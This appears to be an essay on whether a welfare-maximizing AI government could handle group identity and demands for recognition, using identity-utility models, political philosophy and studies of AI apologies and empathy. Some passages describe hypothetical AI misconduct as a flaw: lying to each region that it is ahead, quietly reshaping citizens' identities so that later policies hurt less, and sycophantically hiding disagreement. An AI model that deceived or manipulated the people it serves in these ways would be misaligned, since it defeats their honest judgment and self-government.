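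Their basic model treats such episodes as a game. We can apply it to the mining town with invented numbers. Suppose that a "real miner" does not work at the new solar plant. Tom would gain 10 units from a job there but lose 2 in self-image. His workmate Jack, who gets 10 units from mining, would lose 6 because Tom's choice makes Jack feel less of a miner. Jack can win back those 6 units by shunning Tom, but he would lose 3 by doing so and Tom would lose 9. Jack would shun him, since losing 3 is better than losing 6. Tom can foresee that he would end up with 10 − 2 − 9 = −1, so he stays in the mine, where he gets 0.

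The total is then 10. If the government deterred Jack from shunning Tom, Tom would take the job and the total would be (10 − 2) + (10 − 6) = 12, so a maximizer would protect him. But if Jack lost 9 units from Tom's choice instead of 6, the total with protection would be only 9, and the maximizer would not protect Tom. The more offended Jack is, the weaker Tom's claim to protection becomes. Akerlof and Kranton connect this with a conflict that the economist Amartya Sen identified in 1970 between individual liberty and the satisfaction of everyone's preferences. A government cannot protect both Jack from the discomfort of Tom's choice and Tom from Jack's response.

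Akerlof and Kranton's model is mainly about how members of a group should behave. Shayo (2009), in *A Model of Social Identity with an Application to Political Economy*, adds a concern for how well the group is doing compared with others. In his model, a person who identifies with a group has the utility

own material payoff − β × (distance from the group)² + γ × (status of the group).

Distance measures how much the person differs from a typical member. Status depends on the group's material payoff minus that of a rival or reference group, and on anything else that gives the group prestige. The constants β and γ set how much each part matters. Shayo based the status term partly on the experiments in which people gave up money to put a meaningless group ahead.

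### Two groups and one total

The status term alone is enough to show what happens when a government adds everyone up. Suppose a country has two groups, A and B, with nA and nB members and average goods of mA and mB. Each person's utility is their own goods plus s times their group's average lead over the other group, where s measures how much they care about the lead. The lead is mA − mB for a member of A and mB − mA for a member of B. The sum over the whole population is

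all goods + s(nA − nB)(mA − mB).

If the groups are the same size, nA − nB is zero and the identity part disappears, however large s is. The system then acts as if nobody cared about their group. A defender can fairly say that this is correct, because one group's lead is the other's deficit and no policy could please both. But the system still has to put the new hospital in one region or the other. It might choose based on a small saving in building costs, and people in both regions would find that it had given no weight to the question they cared about most.

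When the groups differ in size, the identity part favours the majority. Suppose A has 60 members, B has 40, and s is 0.5. Moving one unit of goods from B to A raises A's average by 1/60 and lowers B's by 1/40, so the gap grows by about 0.042. Each member of A gains half of that, which adds up to 1.25, and B's members lose about 0.83 in total. The overall total therefore rises by about 0.42, although the quantity of goods is unchanged.

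Each further unit has the same effect, so the system continues until the minority has nothing. If everyone started with 10 units, the total would rise from 1,000 to about 1,167. The system would make the transfer even if some of the goods were lost on the way, as long as the loss was less than about 36 percent.

A smaller minority does even worse. With 90 people in A and 10 in B, destroying one unit of the minority's goods raises the total by 3, although nobody receives anything. The lost unit subtracts 1 and the minority's lower standing subtracts 0.5, but the majority's larger lead adds 4.5.

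How strongly people feel matters as much as how many of them there are. If members of the two groups care to different degrees, sA and sB, the identity part becomes (sA·nA − sB·nB)(mA − mB). A minority of 40 with an s of 0.8 outweighs a majority of 60 with an s of 0.5, because 40 × 0.8 is 32 and 60 × 0.5 is 30. Leaders on both sides would therefore have a reason to make their followers care more about being ahead, and a government that was supposed to replace the contest between passions would reward the leaders who aroused them best.

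The two kinds of welfare-optimizing AI government also differ in whether they have a reason to deceive people. Harsanyi objected to theories that equate utility with happiness, because people want real success and respect and "do not want to live in a fool's paradise". A system that maximized reported life satisfaction could tell each group that it was two units ahead. If everyone believed this, two groups of 50 would each gain 50 units of identity utility, with no change in their goods. A system that maximized preferences would have no reason to tell this lie, because each group wants to be ahead, not just to believe it is.

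### What diminishing returns change

The example so far assumes that an extra unit is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one. A more realistic assumption is that it is worth less to people who already have a lot. Let the value of a person's own goods be 10 times the natural logarithm of the amount. An extra unit is then worth about 2 to someone with 5 units, 1 to someone with 10, and 0.5 to someone with 20.

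Each transfer still adds about 0.42 in identity utility, but it now takes goods from people who need them more and more, so the system eventually stops. If everyone starts with 10 units, the transfers end when an extra unit is worth 0.42 more to a member of the minority than to a member of the majority. At that point each member of the majority has about 11.5 units and each member of the minority about 7.8. If the majority had started with 14 units each and the minority with 4, the system would have moved goods to the minority.

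Diminishing returns therefore protect the minority from ruin, but its members still end up with about a third less than everyone else, only because there are fewer of them. If s doubles to 1, the gap widens, and majority members get about 12.6 units while minority members get about 6.1.

A real system would also have to measure s, and small errors could change the decision. In the earlier calculation, closing the coal mine produced a net gain of 24,000 units of life satisfaction over three years. Suppose 400,000 other people in the region see the closure as an insult, and each loses 0.02 points of satisfaction for those three years. Their losses total 24,000 units, which cancels the gain. If scores vary between people with a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a change that small would take surveys of nearly 80,000 people before and after the closure. Even then, it would be hard to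 separate the effect of the insult from the effects of everything else that happened between the surveys.

### Leaving out hostile preferences

Philosophers noticed the problem with majorities long before anyone proposed an AI government. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, recalls Bernard Williams's example of a prejudiced majority that finds the mere presence of a small minority "very disagreeable". If the majority is large enough and its prejudice strong enough, a utilitarian calculation could favour removing the minority. Sen made a related point by comparing two societies in which each person's utility is the same. A theory based only on utilities cannot distinguish between them, even though a poor person has gained from redistribution in one and from being allowed to torture someone in the other.

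The philosopher R. M. Hare replied that such cases are fantasies, since no actual persecutor wants his victims gone as intensely as they would suffer. Chang answers that such intensity is not needed, because for any given strength of feeling, some ratio of persecutors to victims will make the persecutors' preferences outweigh the victims' suffering. The example with 60 and 40 people is even harder for Hare to dismiss, because it involves an ordinary majority with a mild wish to be ahead.

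The standard fix is to exclude some preferences. In the 1970s the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what one has oneself, from external preferences, about what other people should have. He argued that counting external preferences lets some people count twice, once for themselves and again through those who wish them well. Robert Goodin called this filtering "laundering preferences". As Chang notes, Goodin also pointed out that people's reasons for wanting something still provide information about their utility. A utilitarian can therefore consider motives without adding something wholly foreign to the theory.

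Harsanyi wanted to exclude all external preferences from the social total. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng likewise argues that social evaluation should ignore concern for other people's welfare, whether kind or malicious, except where it affects the person's own feelings. On Ng's view, a miner's pleasure in his region's success would still count, and presumably so would his pleasure in the port's failure.

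In the example, the wish for a lead, s(mA − mB), combines a wish for one's own group to do well with a wish for the other group to do badly. A careful filter could spare harmless group pride by keeping the first wish and deleting the second, but Harsanyi's stricter filter would delete both.

| What counts for each person | Total when s = 0.5 | Effect of moving one unit from the 40 to the 60 |
|---|---|---|
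| Own goods and the group's lead | All goods + 10(mA − mB) | +0.42 |
| Own goods and the group's own average | 1.5 × all goods | 0 |
| Own goods only | All goods | 0 |

The careful filter protects the minority, but it does so by making pride irrelevant. When everyone takes equal pride in their own group's goods, the total is one and a half times what it would be without pride, so the same policies rank highest. With diminishing returns, the only difference is that the system gives somewhat more weight to the total quantity of goods relative to how evenly people share them.

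If one group is prouder than the other, harmless pride does affect the result, but unfairly. With an s of 0.5 in A and 0.2 in B, each unit moved from B to A raises the total by 0.3. Goods in A count for more because more people take pleasure in them. Dworkin objected to this double counting.

On this simple model, the repaired system either ignores group pride or favours the most cohesive group. Mouffe could say that the maximizer's reply fails in both cases. But the model measures standing only in material goods. A government could raise the prestige of both groups at once, for instance by commemorating a mining disaster in one region and a shipwreck in the other. If the filter kept pride, the system would count this benefit, which a measure of material goods would leave out.

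The system would also have to tell pride from malice in practice. Harsanyi thought that people who are pleased when their team wins want the victory itself, not only the pleasure. That seems right, and the desire is harmless, but the team can't win unless another team loses. A miner who wants his region to be ahead of the port may be proud of the region, contemptuous of the port, or both, and he would give the same survey answer in each case. If people learned that the system excluded contempt, they would describe theirs as pride.

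It is also hard to decide which desires concern a person's own life. Harsanyi discusses a proposal by several philosophers to count desires about one's family and close friends, because those people significantly affect one's own life, and to leave out desires about remote parts of the universe. A mining community of 50,000 falls between these cases. A miner will never meet most of its members, but if he identifies with them, he may feel that what happens to them happens to him.

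Someone has to decide which preferences count, and people will disagree about it. Chang, who calls his own theory liberal, would exclude racist and malicious preferences on liberal grounds. Mouffe also thinks a democracy must exclude some demands, but she considers the boundary a political decision that opponents should be able to contest. If the designers of an AI government fixed the boundary in advance, they would settle one of the main questions of politics themselves.

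### When policy changes what people want

The sum also takes people's preferences as given, whereas Mouffe argues that politics helps to form them. The economists Akerlof and Kranton agree with her on this point, writing that "politics is often a battle over identity", in which leaders try to change what people want. Their examples include Gandhi's Salt March, which inspired an Indian national identity, and the French Revolution, which turned subjects into citizens.

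In Shayo's model, an ordinary tax can have a similar effect. In his numerical example, 70 percent of people are poor, with an income of 50, and the rest are rich, with an income of 150. The government shares out the tax revenue equally, and higher rates waste more. Poor voters are the majority, so they get the rate they prefer. They want a rate of 34 percent if they identify with the nation, but 50 percent if they identify with their class, because they then also care about catching up with the rich.

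Each tax rate can then sustain the identity that led people to choose it. Under the low tax, the poor remain far behind and their class has low status, so they prefer to identify with the nation. Under the high tax, the gap is smaller and the class has more prestige, so they identify with it. For some values of the distance term, both outcomes are stable for the same population. A system told to give the majority the tax rate it wants would then have two correct answers, and its choice would help determine whether the majority identified with their class or with the nation.

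*Identity and Redistribution* (Lindqvist and Östling, 2008) reaches a similar result for class and ethnicity. In its model, the poor identify as poor when taxes are high, but at least some identify with their ethnic group instead when taxes are low. This resembles the displacement claim, since ethnic identity becomes more common where class politics is weak. But the cause in the model is the tax rate, while Mouffe blames the lack of a real choice between parties.

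Shayo also compared survey data from modern democracies. National identification was more common among poorer people, and in most of the economically advanced countries it was associated with less support for redistribution. Among well-established democracies, differences in national identification accounted statistically for 60 to 72 percent of the variation in redistribution. This strong correlation comes from a small number of countries, and it can't establish whether identity affects redistribution, the reverse, or both, as in Shayo's model.

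Once policy can change identity, an optimizer has a reason to change it. Suppose the 60 people in A have 12 units each and the 40 in B have 7. The identity part of the total is 100 times s, so making everyone twice as partisan by raising s from 0.5 to 1 adds 50 units without producing any goods. If the minority were ahead instead, the optimizer would raise the total by making people less partisan. With the careful filter, more pride always raises the total, so the optimizer would always have a reason to promote it.

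Economists would object that totals based on different preferences are not comparable, so the system should judge every policy by people's current preferences. That removes the reward for making people easier to please, but a system that must satisfy today's preferences over 30 years will treat any later change of mind as an obstacle. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that optimizing for a person's current preferences risks manipulating their later ones.

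Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also consider using informed preferences, which Harsanyi defended. These are the preferences a person would have if he knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. Harsanyi's example is a man with pneumonia who asks for the wrong medicine because he thinks it is the right one. A doctor who gives him the right one is doing what the patient really wants. But a young man who joins a strike and becomes a committed trade unionist has not corrected a mistake about the facts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that when people's values really change, the later preferences need not be better informed than the earlier ones. That leaves the problem of deciding which changes are legitimate, and they accept that it has no obvious solution.

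None of this requires lies or propaganda. Suppose a system that plans decades ahead finds that closing the mine would do harm mainly because people are attached to it. It could stop funding the brass band and the annual gala, which look like poor value on most measures, and close the mine 20 years later. On Mouffe's account of how people learn what to feel, children who grew up without these practices would care less about the mine, so surveys would record hardly any loss when it closed.

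Elected governments also shape identities, through schools, public holidays and subsidies for the arts, but they have rivals who want to shape them differently and may win the next election. An AI government without rivals could keep changing the people whose satisfaction it was supposed to measure. Banning deliberate persuasion would not be enough to prevent this, because in Shayo's model a tax rate changes identities as a side effect.

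### AI systems that aggregate preferences or draft agreement

AI researchers have built small versions of both models of democracy that Mouffe rejects. One, an example of aggregation, is a system that Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind trained in 2022 to design rules for sharing the proceeds of an investment game. Players started with unequal funds and voted on the rules, and a majority preferred the system's rule to the researchers' alternatives. The players were strangers with no group to defend, so we can learn little about identity from their votes.

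In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher. British participants wrote down their opinions on political questions, and a language model drafted statements that a whole group might endorse. The system pursued this deliberative aim by aggregating preferences. It predicted how each member would rank the drafts, chose one with a voting rule, and used the members' criticisms to revise it. Participants preferred its statements to those written by human mediators, and the groups became less divided.

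These systems used models far weaker than today's, but better models would not answer Mouffe's objection, which is to the systems' aim. Some of the same researchers have come to share part of that objection. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), which Koster co-wrote, cites Mouffe in support of the view that societies last because they have ways of resolving conflict, not because their members share goals. It criticizes the idea that disagreement is ultimately misunderstanding, and gives the Habermas Machine paper as an example of that idea. The criticism is a little harsh, since two camps could endorse a joint statement about the mine while wanting different things, but the statement would not settle whether the mine should close.

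Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attack preference aggregation more directly. They point out that what people tell a researcher, what would be good for them, and what they think best all things considered may differ. In their example, most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, but still think it should not do so. Similarly, a miner might say he would enjoy living in a town richer than the port, without thinking the government should arrange it. A system that added up people's answers about what they would enjoy would treat private wishes as political demands.

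Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards that the affected people negotiate, with different standards for different roles, instead of maximizing anything. They argue that agreeing on such norms is easier than agreeing on how to compare everyone's preferences. That is plausible for an assistant or a self-driving car, but less so for a system that decides national policy, because the losers can't switch to a different system. They admit that disagreement is more dangerous when an AI system imposes large costs on others. Mouffe would probably accept negotiated standards as a temporary settlement between adversaries. She would reject their further hope of justifying the standards on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject, which is close to the deliberative model.

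The way a system collects preferences can also hide what people care about. Many AI developers ask people to choose between two options, one case at a time. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that this method can miss concerns about how a rule works as a whole, such as proportionality or equal treatment. The strongest concerns of this kind don't affect the answers at all. The result seems to apply to concerns about the standing of groups, which they don't discuss. People in the mining region might accept the closure of the pit, the loss of the hospital and the new road to the port as separate decisions, and still object to a government under which their region loses every time.

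Conversation would let people explain such things in their own words, but Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, warn that chatbots trained on human approval tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. A system may therefore reflect the full range of opinion across the population while hiding disagreement from each individual. They found signs of this in small tests on two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, that are now well behind the best. If an AI government behaved this way, the miners and the neighbours could each believe the state was on their side until it announced its decision.

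Vishwarupe and colleagues want AI systems to make disagreement visible and to change position only for good reasons. This would help people see that they have opponents, but it would not give them a way to defeat those opponents, which Mouffe thinks a democracy must also offer.

Other researchers think AI development already gives too much weight to people's preferences. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that these preferences often lead societies into dysfunction, and that negotiating with people who hold harmful values risks endorsing those values. They propose a fixed minimum of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness for AI systems, with room for different values above it. The honesty requirement would forbid an AI from telling each region that it is ahead. But Kazeev and Phan leave contested goals to what they call legitimate value tradeoffs, so their minimum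 would not decide whether the mine should close.

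## Demands for recognition and whether an AI government could meet them

A maximizer that counts identity utility treats a group's standing as an amount that policy can raise or lower. But people who feel slighted often want recognition specifically, which is the acknowledgment by others that a person or group has a certain worth, status or identity. The miners might accept that their pit has to close and still want people in the capital to admit that they heated their homes with the miners' coal for a century while making fun of the miners' accent.

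### What recognition is

People can be well off and still lack recognition. Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, repeat the political theorist Nancy Fraser's example of a Black Wall Street banker who has trouble getting a taxi to stop for him, a problem that a higher salary would not solve.

Recognition also differs from identification. A miner can identify with his union whatever outsiders think of it, but he depends on other people for recognition, and he needs more from them than an accurate description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition*, recognizing a person for some feature means valuing the person for it, and often taking on a duty to act accordingly. A census that correctly lists a woman as a speaker of a minority language does not recognize her in this sense, because it only records a fact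 about her.

Philosophers distinguish respect, which people owe equally to everyone, from esteem, which they give for particular qualities or achievements. Equal legal rights are the clearest public form of respect, so a government that grants them recognizes people to that extent. But a woman may have the same rights as her neighbours and still find that her children's schoolbooks describe her people as backward.

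Most theories of recognition go back to Hegel. In early lectures, he said he thought that a person who attacks someone else's property mainly wants to remind the owner, who took possession without considering anyone else, that other people count too. In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), he described two people who fight to prove that they value freedom more than their lives. If one dies, the survivor has nobody left to recognize him. If one gives in and becomes a slave, the master is recognized only by someone he considers unfit to judge, so the recognition is worth little to him. Hegel concluded that people get adequate recognition only from those whose own standing they accept, and that they need institutions to secure it for everyone.

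An AI government's acknowledgment of the miners would matter to them only if they thought its judgment of them counted. It could not meet that condition just by performing well.

### Taylor, Honneth and Fraser

Charles Taylor called recognition a "vital human need" in his 1992 essay *The Politics of Recognition*. He argued that a society that demeans a group can damage how the group's members see themselves. Taylor distinguished a politics of universalism, in which people seek the same dignity and rights for everyone, from a politics of difference, in which members of a group ask others to value what is distinctive about it.

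The politics of difference is hard to satisfy because praise for a culture from someone who knows nothing about it isn't real esteem, and may come across as a further insult. Taylor therefore asked only for openness, and for a presumption that traditions with a long history contain something valuable. If the mining valley had its own language, an AI government could read everything ever written in it, which no minister has time to do. But its praise would be worthless if its designers had built it to find every culture equally admirable.

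The German philosopher Axel Honneth distinguishes three forms of recognition. Love and care in childhood give people self-confidence, legal rights give them self-respect, and society's appreciation of their contributions gives them self-esteem. On his account, mass unemployment harms people even when benefits replace their wages, because it removes the usual way of earning esteem. Critics reply that no culturally neutral standard can settle whose work deserves more esteem, and that people also value things about themselves that don't benefit anyone else.

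Honneth treats demands for a fairer share of wealth as demands for recognition too. Fraser disagrees, pointing out that a company may move its factory abroad for profit without having any opinion of the workers it lays off. Her standard is "parity of participation", meaning that social arrangements should let all adults deal with one another as peers. For this they need enough money, and institutions that do not systematically belittle them. A government can improve one and damage the other, for instance by giving people money in a way that brands them as parasites.

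Fraser's standard also gives a government grounds to refuse some demands. White supremacists may say that living beside other races hurts their self-esteem, but meeting their demands would subordinate others. A government could refuse on the same grounds when a religious minority wants approval for practices that subordinate its own women.

Fraser wrote in 2003 that parity "cannot be calculated by an algorithmic metric or method". Engelmann and Susser agree, because no objective marker shows when a society has reached parity, and people have to argue about it in public. But judges apply contested standards without any metric, and current AI systems can weigh arguments in a similar way. Still, however well an AI government reasoned, its reasoning alone could not give the people concerned a part in deciding what equal standing requires.

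Engelmann and Susser also doubt that a system can recognize a group by describing it accurately. They cite an analysis of image searches in which "doctors" returned mostly men and "nurses" mostly women. The results roughly matched the American workforce but arguably still reinforced women's lower status. Members of a group disagree about who belongs to it and what it stands for. Developers who average members' answers into a single target for the system to match are settling that disagreement for the group.

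### Markell's warning

The political theorist Patchen Markell goes further and doubts that people should seek recognition from a state at all. In *Bound by Recognition* (2003), he argues that people who ask a state to recognize them also accept its authority to do so, which strengthens its hold on them. One of his examples is the emancipation of the Jews in nineteenth-century Prussia, where the state granted rights and expected its new citizens to put their loyalty to it first. The French Marxist Louis Althusser had made the point more harshly, describing recognition as the means by which a state makes people choose between obeying it and losing their social existence.

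The warning applies with some force to an AI government that was good at granting recognition. If it offered schools and road signs in the language of any community that could document its history, every group would have a reason to petition it, to present itself in whatever form the system accepted, and to silence members who spoke the language differently or did not care about it. A ministry of culture can already create these incentives, but people can vote out the government that runs it.

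Markell would replace the search for recognition with "acknowledgment," which means accepting that nobody can know in advance who other people will turn out to be. This is attractive advice for citizens, but it offers little to a group that needs a court interpreter now.

Mouffe's adversaries recognize each other in one limited sense, since each accepts the other's right to fight. But that recognition is a condition of the contest, and they are fighting to win, not for recognition. The miners could get an apology, a museum and a public holiday and still want the pit kept open. An AI government that met every demand for recognition would therefore still face the conflicts that Mouffe considers political.

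### Offers of money and symbolic concessions

The best evidence that a symbolic gesture can succeed where money fails comes from the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) presented hypothetical peace deals to 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

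All the participants opposed the compromises in the deals. For some of them the issue was also a sacred value, which the researchers defined as something a person refuses to trade for peace however much his people would gain. Forty-six percent of the settlers held the Land of Israel sacred. Among the students, 54 percent held both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return sacred, and around 80 percent of the refugees held the right of return sacred.

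The researchers ran two experiments with each population. In each experiment, they randomly assigned a third of the participants to respond to each of three deals. The basic deal required a painful compromise from the participants' own side. The second deal added a material benefit to the basic one. The third instead added a symbolic concession by the other side, designed to bring no practical gain.

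| Participants | Basic deal | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Settlers | Israel recognizes the legitimacy of the right of return but takes in no refugees | Israelis live in peace and prosperity, free of war and terrorism | Palestinians recognize the Jewish people's right to the Land of Israel |
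| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Palestinians recognize the Jewish people's right to Israel, and refugees settle only in Palestine | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity, free of Israeli violence | Israel recognizes the historic legitimacy of the right of return |
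| Students | Palestinians recognize the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognizes the Palestinians' right to a state and apologizes for the wrongs done to them |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

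The material benefit softened opposition to the deal among people who had no sacred value at stake, as an economist would expect. It made people who did have one at stake angrier and more disgusted, and they expressed more support for violent opposition to the deal. Resentment of money from an enemy cannot fully explain this, since in two of the experiments the money came from third parties and in two others the benefit was a life without violence.

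The symbolic concession reduced their opposition. The odds of intense anger and disgust among the students fell by about half, as did the odds that a refugee would feel joy on hearing of a suicide attack. Among the settlers, the odds of intense support for violence fell by three quarters. If 16 percent of them had intensely supported violence in response to the basic deal, fewer than 5 percent would have done so with the concession added. The concession did not seem to make anyone more confident that the deal would work, so people were apparently responding to the gesture itself.

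The researchers also interviewed political figures in 2006, and two of them wanted a statement from the other side before bargaining began. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas leader, said, "let Israel apologize for our tragedy in 1948", and only then would he talk about negotiating over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once Hamas had recognized Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state.

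A system that worked out what the miners' attachment was worth in money and offered them that sum could therefore make the most committed miners more hostile. A maximizer could learn from the same experiments and offer a symbolic concession instead, so this objection isn't fatal. But the maximizer could not assume, as the simple models do, that a larger payment always makes a policy more acceptable.

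### How far the findings extend

The deals were hypothetical, and people may not support in practice what they say they would support in a survey. Only about 90 to 140 people with a sacred value responded to each version. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which make statistical significance easier to reach by counting only differences in the predicted direction. They assigned the deals at random but could not do the same with sacred values, so the people who reacted badly to money may have differed from the others in other ways too.

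It is also unclear whether recognition itself produced the effect. Ginges and colleagues had predicted the effect on the grounds that people find a loss easier to bear when the other side suffers one too. Some of the concessions, such as giving up a claim to the West Bank, were mainly losses for the side making them, while others consisted almost entirely of recognition. All of them had a similar effect, so recognition may work partly because it hurts those who grant it.

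In The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), the anthropologist Scott Atran reports that he, Ginges and Medin found the same backfire effect in research that also covered Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. It appeared over issues that originally had no religious content, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability. A coal mine could presumably become sacred in this sense too. But these results come from one group of collaborators and would be more convincing if others confirmed them. A later review, *What Sustains Wars* (2025), still warns that trying to buy off committed adversaries could backfire, but accepts that calculations of advantage may also play a large part in such conflicts.

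*Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* (2025) limits the finding further. It studied representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians and found that both populations valued 55 of 256 possible deals above the status quo. The most popular deals brought practical benefits, such as freedom of movement, access to holy sites and the release of prisoners. Recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people was also a common element. On average, then, ordinary people on both sides do seem to weigh gains and losses. But an average can hide a minority for whom the issue is sacred, and a small minority willing to use violence can wreck an agreement that most people would accept.

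### Legal and material recognition

An AI government could pass a language law as easily as any other government. It could provide schools, court interpreters and road signs in the valley's language, and use cheap machine translation to let people use that language at every public office. It could also return land that an earlier government had taken, and it would not need to have feelings about the valley to do any of this.

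Such measures would count as recognition on most theories. Philosophers disagree about whether a state or a company can recognize anyone in the full sense, but they broadly agree that an institution such as a constitution can disrespect people, because it expresses the attitudes of those who designed or maintain it. The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit distinguished a decent society, whose institutions do not humiliate people, from a civilized one, whose members do not humiliate each other. An AI government could plausibly run a decent society, and might do it better than officials who look down on the people they serve.

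An AI government would have more trouble making rights secure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person with a legal right can insist on it whatever reasons others bring against it. A maximizer, however, would grant language rights because they raised total welfare. If the valley had only 300 speakers left and their school was very expensive, it would have a reason to close the school. It could promise never to do so, and might calculate that the speakers' security was worth the expense. But the speakers would then have to trust that the calculation would continue to favour them, or the designers would have to prevent the system from revoking the right.

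Demands for equal political rights are harder still for an AI government to meet. Equal democratic rights recognize citizens as able to judge what is good for the whole community, and not only what they want for themselves. A government that chose policy for them would deny them this recognition. For most of history, men treated women like children, as if they could not take responsibility for shaping the rules of their community, and an AI government with full authority would put every citizen in that position. Its defenders could answer that it treats everyone alike, so nobody is subordinate to a fellow citizen, and that Fraser's parity concerns relations between members of society. But citizens can be equal to one another and still all be treated like children. A system that polled them on each question and obeyed the answer would at least let them judge.

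### Whether its apology could count

Several of the symbolic concessions involved words of acknowledgment, and one included an apology. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) argues that a chatbot cannot apologize at all. The paper starts from the philosopher Nick Smith's account of a "categorical apology", the most serious kind. Someone who makes one gives a true account of what happened, accepts blame for something they were responsible for, names the moral principle they broke, treats the victim as a moral agent, commits to not doing it again, and means it. A bank's recorded apology to callers on hold has almost none of these features. Magnus and colleagues think a chatbot's apology is of the same kind, however well it fits the occasion.

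Magnus and colleagues' main reason is that an apology is something one party does to another, and it works only if each recognizes the other as a moral agent. A victim who accepts an apology treats the offender as accountable and able to change. They also point out that chatbots tend to apologize whenever somebody complains, even if the chatbots have done nothing wrong.

Other parts of the argument are out of date. Magnus and colleagues stress that many chatbots forget a conversation once it ends and that chatbots cannot make plans, but AI systems now work on long tasks and can keep records of what they did. Magnus and colleagues themselves expect better systems to name the principle that makes a harm wrong and to signal credibly that they will avoid the same error. An AI government would have two further advantages over a chatbot. It could accept responsibility for closing the mine because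 it would have closed it, and it could publish a change to its decision rule that outsiders could check.

An AI government might feel no remorse when it apologizes, but that matters less in politics than in private life. When a prime minister apologizes for something the state did before she was born, nobody expects her to feel personal guilt. Her apology counts because she speaks for the country. The more serious problem is whether an AI system could speak for a country whose citizens had not chosen it and may not have known what it was going to say.

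The system would also lose very little by making a concession. In the experiments, the other side admitted something painful or gave up a claim it held sacred, but an AI government has no homeland or history of its own to defend. The most valuable thing it could give up is probably its authority, for example by giving the valley permanent control over its schools and land. That would be a real concession to the valley, whether or not the loss mattered to the system.

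People would also suspect a maximizer's motives. Given the 2007 results, it would offer apologies because they reduce resistance and require giving up almost nothing. Politicians also apologize for tactical reasons, but they may mean it too, whereas a pure maximizer would choose every word for its effect on total welfare. To test how much this matters, researchers could repeat the study and tell some participants that a computer had picked the concession as the easiest way to calm them down. If the concession still worked, recognition would require less sincerity than most theories assume.

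### How people receive apologies and empathy from machines

So far, researchers have studied much smaller offences. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to compare pairs of apologies from a chatbot that had made a mistake with a fictional user. Participants generally preferred apologies that explained the error. When the chatbot had shown gender bias, by suggesting nursing or teaching to a woman who wanted to be an engineer, they preferred an apology that acknowledged how she felt. This hints that an insult to someone's identity calls for more than an explanation. But participants judged apologies made to someone else, and none of the apologies came from a human.

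There is more evidence about empathy. Rubin, Perry and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, who rated identical messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found a much smaller penalty for messages labelled as AI-written. In their first experiment, 641 people rated advice for a friend whose relationship was in trouble. AI-written advice scored 4.13 out of 5 for quality when labelled as human-written and 3.91 when labelled as AI-written. Human-written advice scored 3.64 even when labelled as human-written.

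People can also choose a human's empathy over an AI's even when they rate the AI's higher. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined a painful situation and chose whether a human or an AI would respond to it. Across three experiments with 543 people, they chose the human 57 to 62 percent of the time. Yet they felt more heard when they chose the AI, by 0.84 points on a seven-point scale in the second experiment. The gap shrank to 0.21 points in the third, where the human responses came from a set that earlier researchers had picked for quality.

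Of these studies, *Empathy on Demand* (2026) comes closest to addressing a demand for recognition, because it concerns verbal harassment, which demeans people as well as upsetting them. Participants felt more heard and better able to cope after reading AI responses than after reading human experts' responses. The average scores for feeling heard were 5.43 and 4.15.

An AI government could therefore probably comfort people quite well, even if they knew it was an AI. But these studies measured how individuals felt after a private exchange with someone who had never wronged them. Recognition is partly public, because it changes how others have to treat a person. If a machine sympathized with every miner in private and the rest of the country kept laughing at their accent, the miners would feel better but their standing would stay the same. A system that maximized reported life satisfaction would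 count this as a success.

Philosophers who worry that recognition can serve as ideology raise a similar problem. They give the example of a maid whose employers praise her for being dutiful. The praise strengthens her sense of her own worth but may also weaken her will to demand something better.

### Whether a machine can recognize anyone

The best argument that a machine could recognize people starts from the idea that a community can confer standing. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats an AI's status as something people collectively enact, so respecting an AI means giving proper weight to the role, rights and responsibilities they have assigned to it. Courts already work somewhat like this. When a judge finds that the police wronged a family, the finding changes the family's public standing because of her office, whatever she privately feels. If citizens gave an AI system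 a similar office, its finding that the country had wronged the miners might count for the same reason. The system would also belong to neither region and could know the evidence better than any judge.

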